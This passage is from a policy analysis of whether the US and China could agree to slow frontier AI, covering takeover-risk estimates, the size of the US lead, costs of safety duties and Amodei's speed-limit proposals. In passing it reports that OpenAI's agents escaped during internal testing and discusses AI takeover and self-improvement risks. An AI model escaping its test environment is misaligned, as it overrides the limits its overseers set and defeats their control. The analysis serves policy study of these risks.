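A few days later, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and "significantly more than" 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He cited the hundreds of mathematical results AI systems had produced in about a month and METR's findings about Anthropic. Over three years, he put the chance near 50% if the companies took no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*). A steady 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years, so the higher figure implies that the danger grows or that careless companies would make it much worse.

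In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano argues that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Otherwise, he says, China could steal the most advanced system just as it was becoming dangerous, and American developers would be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

These estimates would strongly affect the choices of a government that believed them. At a 50% risk, the leader in the worked example would accept an equal deal, and the confident rival would accept one that preserved the leader's lead. Both would still be slightly better off cheating on an equal deal, since 50% is just below the 52.5% threshold. Roussel and colleagues use a risk of 15%, based on pre-2026 surveys of AI researchers, and at that level the leader would refuse both deals. The comparison is rough because Christiano was not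 estimating how much a treaty would reduce the risk, and a takeover need not be the same as a catastrophe valued at zero.

Christiano's numbers are one expert's judgment, and no method exists for checking them. Those earlier surveys found that between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction or a permanent loss of control, which means that many put the chance lower. Rendall and colleagues also cite sceptics who doubt that AI can improve itself explosively, or who expect factories, procurement and institutions to slow its effects. A government persuaded by the sceptics might put the risk of racing below 14%. By the worked example's arithmetic, it should then reject an equal treaty even if it were certain that its rival would comply.

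## How much restraint can the leader afford before its rival catches up?

A leader that thinks the race is dangerous but has no agreement with its rival can still take some precautions alone. How many it can take depends on the size of its lead and how much each precaution slows it down. If the leader is six months ahead and the rival doesn't slow down, the rival draws level once precautions have delayed the leader by six months in total. A cautious government would stop well before that, to keep some of its lead in reserve.

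### How large the lead is

Most published estimates of the US lead over China compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. This works as a rough comparison of the two countries because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on an index of many benchmarks. On December 3, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier, which puts China about three months behind.

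The measured lag depends on which release date one uses. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model came out. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that customers could already use Kimi through Moonshot's own service on October 23. Using that date, the lag was only 52 days. On another index from the same testing company, Kimi scored 55 on October 23, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

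Open-weight models trail closed ones by more in some skills than in others. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model at hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the cyber gap at four to seven months for slightly older models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. For general capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

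Benchmarks with public questions may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private ones, probably because developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to tests they can see. Comparisons across several years are also difficult because old tests eventually become too easy. SemiAnalysis therefore scored each generation against the best result of its own era, and found that open models took until July 2024 to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from early 2023. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives the widest range, with open models always 6 to 18 months behind.

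All these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, repeats the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that American developers have internal models stronger than their public ones, which suggests that the real American lead is longer than the public one. But Chinese companies hold models back too. Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China, *2028* (2026), describes them as moving away from open releases and keeping their best models proprietary. It puts American systems "at least several months ahead" but describes such estimates as uncertain. Three to seven months is probably a sensible range for planning, with the low end for general ability and the high end for hacking.

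Computing power is much less evenly divided. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. They also report that the capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months, so where the next chips go matters more than who owns the old ones. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, the main Chinese chipmaker, would produce 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter export controls, but Epoch AI's figures also show a large imbalance.

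### How long the lead lasts

The time a lead lasts equals the lead divided by the difference between the two sides' speeds. If a leader six months ahead drops to half speed while its rival keeps its pace, the rival gains half a month every month and catches up after 12 months. But the rival learns partly from the leader, so it may slow down too. If it drops to three quarters of its old speed, it gains a quarter of a month every month and needs 24 months to catch up. With a three-month lead, these times fall to 6 and 12 months.

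The table extends the example to other speeds. Where the rival learns from the leader, it slows half as much as the leader does.

| Leader's speed | Six-month lead, rival keeps its pace | Six-month lead, rival learns from leader | Three-month lead, rival keeps its pace | Three-month lead, rival learns from leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 months | 120 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| 75% | 24 months | 48 months | 12 months | 24 months |
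| 50% | 12 months | 24 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Halt | 6 months | 12 months | 3 months | 6 months |

Even with a three-month lead and a rival that learns nothing from the leader's work, the leader could slow down by 10% for two and a half years, a very long time in AI, before the rival caught up. It could halt for only three months. A leader that wants to keep half its lead in reserve could sustain either for half as long.

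The table shows why it matters how much Chinese developers learn from American ones. One route is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic says Chinese developers have stayed close by distilling American models on a large scale and exploiting loopholes in export controls. Moonshot denies that this explains its progress, and attributes the jump in performance of an earlier model, Kimi K3, to its own architecture.

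The autumn of 2026 provided a rough test of how much Chinese developers depend on American models. American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and for more than two months Chinese developers released no flagship models. Many people took the lull as proof that they had depended on copying. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro with the defences still in place. 佘 (2026), in the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, called it the most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation. The model is evidence against total reliance, but Moonshot could have collected useful answers from American models before the defences tightened, and Chinese developers would still learn from published research and from seeing what American models can do. The assumption that the rival slows half as much as the leader is therefore a guess, and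 a careful leader should also consider the columns where the rival learns nothing from it.

A longer lead would allow more restraint. Anthropic thinks that tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A leader 12 months ahead could run at half speed for two years before a rival that didn't slow down caught up. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also wants to extend the American lead, partly to gain time for managing the risks of automated research. Neither proposal guarantees that the leader would use the extra months for safety rather than for getting further ahead.

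### When AI speeds up the research

The table assumes that AI advances at a steady pace, which is doubtful because AI can speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement). METR spent more than 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

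The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

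It is less clear that the whole industry has sped up. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4 times the earlier rate. IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent data showed no recent speed-up as of August. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, but Bogaart and colleagues point out that this is only one data point.

The leader can slow down more if only it has sped up. Suppose it starts six months ahead and now works at twice the old pace, while the rival still works at the old pace. The leader could halve its speed and keep its whole lead, because the two would then move equally fast. But if the rival doubles its pace too, it can cover six months of progress at the old pace in three, so the lead shrinks to three months before the leader slows down at all. If the leader then halved its speed, the rival would catch up in six months.

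A treaty might go further and forbid the use of AI systems to do AI research. If the leader's research speed has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the ban would slow the leader from 2 times the old pace to about 1.2 times. If it started with a lead equal to six months of progress at the old pace, it would stay ahead of a rival still working at that pace. A rival working at 1.4 times the old pace would catch up in 30 months, and one working at twice the old pace would catch up in seven and a half. The ban's effect on the lead therefore depends mainly on how much AI is speeding up Chinese research, and nobody has published a good estimate of that. China's shortage of chips should limit the speed-up somewhat, since AI systems doing research need computing power both to run and to test their ideas.

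A pacing policy could also let automated research speed up AI progress, but by less than it otherwise would. IFP suggests setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. When a developer crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to safety work or to new applications of existing AI. IFP argues that AI could still improve much faster under this scheme than it does today. The leader would give up only part of the added speed, though a rival that gave up none could still narrow the lead.

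### What each obligation would cost

The table ranks obligations from least to most burdensome for a leader that accepts them alone. The last two rows assume that the rival keeps its pace.

| Obligation | What the leader gives up | Lead spent |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Staff time and some secrecy | Almost none |
| Outside evaluators | Staff time and more secrecy | Almost none, unless methods leak |
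| Model security | Money and some convenience for researchers | Little, and it may save the whole lead |
| Pre-release testing | Weeks of sales for each model | None, if development continues inside the company |
| Speed limit at half pace | Half of its progress | Half a month every month |
| Halt | All of its progress | A month every month |

METR's visit to Anthropic gives some idea of how much work outside evaluation takes. It required the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff and some fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, or roughly half a person-year of METR's work. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. Unlike Anthropic, METR found it plausible that those models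 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

An evaluator that leaked sensitive evidence might harm the leader far more than the loss of the hours its staff spent in interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A leader could reasonably admit an evaluator it trusts and still refuse to let a rival government choose one.

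Model security can preserve more of the leader's advantage than it uses up, because it protects the lead from theft. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies and other bodies agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility. Strict security can slow researchers down, for instance by limiting who may work with a model, but a developer that loses 2% of its speed this way would take more than twelve years to use up a three-month lead.

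How much of its lead a developer loses to pre-release testing depends on what it may do with the model in the meantime. If Anthropic had held Claude Fable 5.1 back for the full 30 days that the American government's voluntary framework allows for, the public lag when Kimi's weights came out could have been as short as 34 days instead of 64. But Anthropic would have had the model all along and could have used it to build the next one. Requiring a test before internal use would delay that work too. Suppose a developer produces a new generation every three months and each one must wait 30 days before it can help with research. In the worst case, each generation would then take four months, so the developer would progress at 75% of its former speed and lose a three-month lead in a year. OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing, so a duty meant to address such incidents would have to apply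 before internal use, despite the greater delay.

### Duties that developers already have

If rivals don't need to reciprocate light duties, American developers should be able to bear some without losing ground. They have done so since January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of how they assess the risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

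New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. None of the three laws requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a model.

The first year of SB 53 supports the claim about light duties. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace while the law applied to it. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models generally lagged by about three months in October 2025 and four in early 2026, so the lead at least didn't shrink when the law took effect. This is weak evidence, because much else changed during the year and the largest companies were already doing much of what the law requires. The New York and Illinois laws have no record yet. Still, Americans have accepted duties to report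 and publish without waiting for China. No state has tried a speed limit on development or a compulsory test that can block a release, and SB 53 provides little evidence about either.

A treaty would also change who receives the reports. If an American developer tells California how an agent broke out of a test, state officials learn about a security flaw, but the same report to Beijing may give Chinese intelligence a working attack. A duty to report incidents that is almost harmless at home could therefore be damaging when extended abroad, unless the treaty limited reports to what other countries needed to protect themselves.

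A treaty that copied California's threshold could bind some American developers while exempting Chinese ones whose models are only months behind, even if its wording were the same for both. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventeenth of the threshold. Its much more speculative estimate for Grok 4, an American model from July 2025, is five times the threshold.

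China also imposes duties on its developers, and some are stricter. The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services require a security assessment and registration before a company launches a public service that could influence opinion. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to check that a model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. Since November 2025, companies have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents, generally within four hours. A Chinese developer therefore faces more official scrutiny before releasing a public chatbot than an American one does.

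But the assessment is mainly about content, and the Interim Measures exempt research and internal use that doesn't serve the public in mainland China. An escape from an internal test, like the one at OpenAI, would fall outside them, though the rules on cybersecurity incidents might apply if the agents damaged a network. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, in The Next Web, cites a more direct test reported by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received. SB 53, an American state law, would not have forced it to refuse either, since the law leaves each developer to write its own safety framework. The two countries' duties cover different dangers, so neither set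 is simply a weaker version of the other.

### Do small delays compound?

Some opponents of going first would reply that no delay is small when AI is improving itself. Anthropic argues that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" because developers with more computing power can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and that this loop will tighten as AI does more of the research. Anthropic uses this to argue for export controls, not against safety duties, but lost time could compound in the same way, because a month's delay to one model would also delay every later model that it helps to build.

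A short delay could matter for military reasons too. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one. Anthropic expects armies to deploy new AI capabilities within weeks. The delays from separate treaty duties also add up, so five duties that each slow the leader by 2% would together slow it by about 10%.

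The arithmetic partly supports this objection. Suppose that AI doubles the pace of research every year and that the rival follows the same path three months behind. If the leader pauses for one month now, then in two years it will be short of where it would have been by about four months of progress at today's pace. The rival will still be two months behind, and because research will be moving faster by then, those two months will be worth about seven months of progress at today's pace, compared with about eleven if the leader had not paused. The pause makes the leader's future lead in capability smaller than it would have been, but still larger than it is today.

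This result depends on the rival staying behind. Compounding is therefore a weak argument against incident reports, which cause almost no delay, but a much stronger one against a duty that delays a developer's own use of every new model. If the true lead is closer to the 52 days between Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi's first appearance than to seven months, two one-month delays would put the rival ahead, and compounding would then favour the rival.

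## What do Washington, Beijing and the AI companies say they would accept?

Few of the people whose consent an AI treaty would need have said plainly which limits they would accept. They more often say what they would refuse. American officials and executives set two main conditions for being bound, and they often treat them as one. The first is that China must accept similar limits, and the second is that the United States must stay ahead whatever China signs. Either condition could be met without the other. China might accept the same limits and catch up with the United States while obeying them, or it might refuse any limits and still fall further behind because it can't get enough chips.

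### The Trump administration

On September 14, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump described fears that AI would destroy humanity as a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. But on September 29 he signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies, and on October 4 he announced a government task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

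Trump's tone has changed more than his terms. In his remark about guardrails, he set a condition about whether the United States ends up in the lead and asked for no promise from China. His remark on November 19 would rule out compulsory tests, and therefore most of what a binding treaty would need from American law. But on the same day he met Xi in Shenzhen, where Bessent says they reached their understanding on military AI. Trump seems more willing to bargain with Xi than to regulate American companies, and a treaty that limited frontier developers would require both.

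Bessent has been more consistent. In September he said that AI companies should answer for what they create but that the United States had to stay ahead of China, according to a Reuters report cited in the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). In his November 10 speech he described the new dialogue with China as "designed to guard against shared risk and prevent misunderstandings between our two systems". He also told his audience to "harbour no illusions" about the differences between the two countries and said their interests would not always coincide, The Express Tribune reported in *US, China to cooperate on managing AI risks* (2026).

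Bessent has also suggested that later talks between the two governments could cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

There is a good case for this approach. Neither government wants a terrorist group to have a biological weapon, so they can work together to prevent this without trusting each other much, and neither has to slow its developers down. If the talks fail, the United States still has its lead. But an incident channel and an exchange of testing methods mostly help after something has gone wrong, or with models that already exist. If the main danger is that developers are improving their models faster than they can learn to control them, Bessent's agenda does not address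 the cause.

### Congress

House Speaker Mike Johnson, who largely decides which bills the House votes on, said on September 15 that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China. He also said that AI companies can regulate themselves. The first claim is a strong argument against a halt by the United States alone, but a much weaker one against audits or incident reports, which would barely slow a leader. China's agreement to a treaty would address only the first claim, because someone who thinks companies can regulate themselves has no reason to want a law even if China passes one.

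Johnson's view may soon matter less. The new Congress meets in January, and *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes the November midterm elections as a "blue wave", meaning large Democratic gains.

Some members of Congress have proposed binding rules without waiting for China to adopt similar ones. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would bar developers from deploying their most advanced models unless they took part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. This requirement would apply even if their Chinese competitors faced no equivalent.

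Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own, which Politico published in October. It would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. That test also depends on the model, not on what China is doing. The draft would have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates complained that the draft was too weak, Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

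Other bills target China. Amodei supports three that would tighten export controls, which *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Bills to restrain American developers are therefore moving separately from bills to restrain Chinese ones. A treaty would probably have to join them, because export controls are among the few things Congress could offer to relax.

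### Amodei's three steps

Amodei has set out the most detailed position of any company leader, and it hardened during 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory outside tests of powerful models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed, much as American aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He wrote that tougher measures might be necessary if AI came to look less like aeroplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials".

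By September he had decided that tests were not enough, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* he proposed three steps.

The first is to let embedded evaluators into every frontier developer. These outside assessors would have continuing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for any other company or country, and had begun working with such evaluators by November.

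In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so Amodei says some of this would need government support. According to Bauschard's summary of Amodei's essay, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

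The third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", and to consider seriously whether anyone can verify compliance. The United States would keep its export controls throughout. Amodei doesn't insist that the steps happen strictly in order, so talks with China could begin at once. But he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

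He hopes that slowing down could gain an extra year or two for safety research, but in November, according to Parekh, he wrote that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Public measurements suggest a lead of three to seven months. If democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, even a 12-month lead gains them just one year, and uses up the whole lead. To gain two years, they must either lengthen the lead or persuade China to slow down too.

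He would use export controls to lengthen it. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The best argument for keeping the controls in a safety plan is that they work without China's consent. Chinese officials have been fairly clear about whether the controls also make China less willing to join the third step.

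### A speed limit on self-improvement

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It proposes a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and lists what Anthropic was already doing. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The table draws on Parekh's summary and on *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

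| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Published its own risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and internal training | Paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve |
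| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors with employee-like access | Begun working with them |
| Speed limit | A waiting period before a much stronger model can help improve the next one | Adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment |
| Pacing | No training or deployment beyond set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security | Delayed its next model's main training run from November to January |

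The newest idea is a speed limit on AI improvement. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model starts work on its successor. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own wait is much shorter, at 14 days. Amodei replies that even a short wait stops a new model from starting that work immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. During the wait, Anthropic's staff can still use the model for safety and security work.

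How far this wait sets a leader back depends on how good its previous model is, because its researchers could keep making progress with that model. If a company made no progress during the wait and otherwise produced a new generation every three months, a 14-day wait for each generation would cut its speed to about 87%. A rival that kept up the original pace would then need almost two years to close a three-month gap. A 60-day wait would cut the company's speed to 60%, and the rival would catch up in seven and a half months.

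In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the year or two he wants.

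Their result also shows why the idea worries people who care about the lead. If China would otherwise arrive 93 days after the United States, the gap Raschka measured in December, a 126-day delay would put China first. If the true gap is seven months, the United States would keep about 40% of its lead. A delay could therefore add little safety and still sacrifice too much of the lead for one country to adopt it alone. This is a good reason to want China to adopt the same waiting period. These figures depend on one model of a process that nobody has yet observed.

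Mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the whole approach is inadequate. After the first essay, he compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he says 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50, and that the driver needs to stop the car.

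Amodei addresses China only briefly in the second essay. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China, must weigh that rivalry against the need for safety, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. So the head of a leading American developer is asking for binding limits on American companies before China accepts any. But he is asking for a statute, which Congress could amend or repeal if China pulled ahead. The United States could not change a treaty by itself, and a government that accepted the law might still refuse to make the same commitment to China in a treaty.

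He also wants the law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz agrees with both points.

### Other companies and their employees

Within hours of the first essay, Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had responded favourably, according to Parekh, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. Musk, who founded xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his view that human-level AI is a greater risk than nuclear weapons. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down. OpenAI had delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards. These responses were encouraging, but Musk endorsed only a general idea, and Altman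 did not commit to a slowdown by saying that OpenAI was considering one.

At the White House on September 29, Trump and six companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists four layers of oversight, with both internal and external audits, and reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding. Amodei says the accord called for steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

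Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, is less impressed and sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That seems a fair description of a voluntary accord. Still, six companies agreed to outside audits when China had promised nothing in return, which suggests that their objection to rules of this kind is not mainly about China. If the White House gave the accord legal force, the United States would have bound its developers first, though only to checks on how they work, with no limit on their speed.

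A leading American AI company's nearest rival is usually another American company. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin points out that Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model only a day before Amodei announced the delay. Even if China ignored a federal law, the law would keep Anthropic from losing ground to its closest competitors by slowing them too. The companies could therefore reasonably accept a domestic speed limit that a president worried about China would reject.

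IFP reports that in July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research in coordination with other countries. That request is much easier to grant than an immediate slowdown by the United States alone. IFP similarly recommends that Washington should use its dialogue with Beijing to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance, so that the two governments could reach an agreement if they later wanted one.

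Some employees are less patient. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned a few days before Amodei's first essay and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

### Is the slowdown self-interested?

Companies that lead a market often gain from rules that hold every competitor in its current position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning that race, had two profitable quarters in a row, and was preparing to go public while telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf concludes that the industry should not regulate itself, even if Amodei's fears are genuine.

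Anthropic has since gone public. It has also made some sacrifices by delaying its next model, holding back releases and starting to move more than 100 technical staff, including several leaders of its capabilities work, to safety and security. Parekh reports that the company's shares nevertheless rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the second essay, although they had fallen below their initial price the week before. A one-day rise is weak evidence about motives, but it makes it harder to call the delay a great sacrifice.

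The critics disagree about what Amodei's plan would do to China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump and thinks the plan helps Beijing. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War and quotes him telling CBS that he has "a hawkish position on China". Each criticism fits one part of the plan. China would probably gain ground if Congress enacted the speed limit without the chip controls. Enacting only the controls would be close to the containment that Shultz objects to.

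Bauschard finds Amodei inconsistent. When Amodei writes about safety, he fears that AI will escape human control, but when he writes about China, he assumes that the same systems will obey the state that built them. Amodei could reply that he doesn't know which will happen and must guard against both. That would be reasonable, but it would also mean that he can't treat an American lead as safe in itself.

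### What China asks for

China set out its official position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The initiative says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, by which China mainly means American export controls. It also calls for AI to stay under human control, as Xi did in Shenzhen.

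Amodei's September essay conflicted with most of this. He asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", to stop smuggling, and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry attacked the plan, and Stan (2026) summarises its response in the headline *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. On the same day, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance.

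Two weeks later, after Trump and Xi had agreed to set up their dialogue, Guo called it an "important pathway" for making AI benefit everyone and asked for a "fairer and more equitable" system of global governance. Beijing was willing to talk while the export controls were in force. Accepting limits under those controls would be a much bigger step, and Guo did not offer to take it in either statement.

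The scholars Qi interviewed think American calls to slow down and American refusals to slow down are both meant to keep China behind. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, of the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, blamed zero-sum thinking and said Americans expect others to treat them as they would treat others. But Zhou also argued that no country can handle AI alone and that the major economies need to coordinate. The Global Times belongs to the Communist Party's newspaper group and probably chose experts close to the official line, so these interviews are better evidence of that line than of the range of Chinese opinion.

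Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group including Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, signed a statement with Western colleagues such as Bengio and Hinton. It said that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The statement addresses the same danger as Amodei's speed limit, but asks for human approval instead of a waiting period. The scientists signed as individuals and did not commit Beijing to anything.

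China's deeper worry is about where an agreement would leave it. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, predicts that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, and argues that Washington should therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, by Epoch AI's figures. If both countries halved their speed of AI development and the chip controls stayed, China would make the same sacrifice as the United States while remaining under the controls. It might also doubt that Washington would ever lift them. The Commerce Department tightened them three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

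The language of the American plans adds to the doubt. Fudan University, in Shanghai, summarised Amodei's June essay as centred on a "trusted coalition" of the United States and its allies, built on common values, which would tighten chip controls and secure democratic leadership in AI. Such a coalition must look to a Chinese official much like the exclusive groups the 2023 initiative opposes.

The American and Chinese conditions therefore conflict. Amodei and Bessent want the United States to stay ahead, and Amodei relies on export controls to make the lead long enough to use some of it for safety work. Tighter controls let the United States show more restraint on its own, but they give China less reason to believe that a shared limit would treat it as an equal. Amodei would keep the controls even in his third step, so his plan offers China protection from dangerous AI but no easing of the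 limits on chips. That might be enough if Chinese leaders became as frightened as Christiano, but probably not if they thought the risk was lower.

### Polls and predictions

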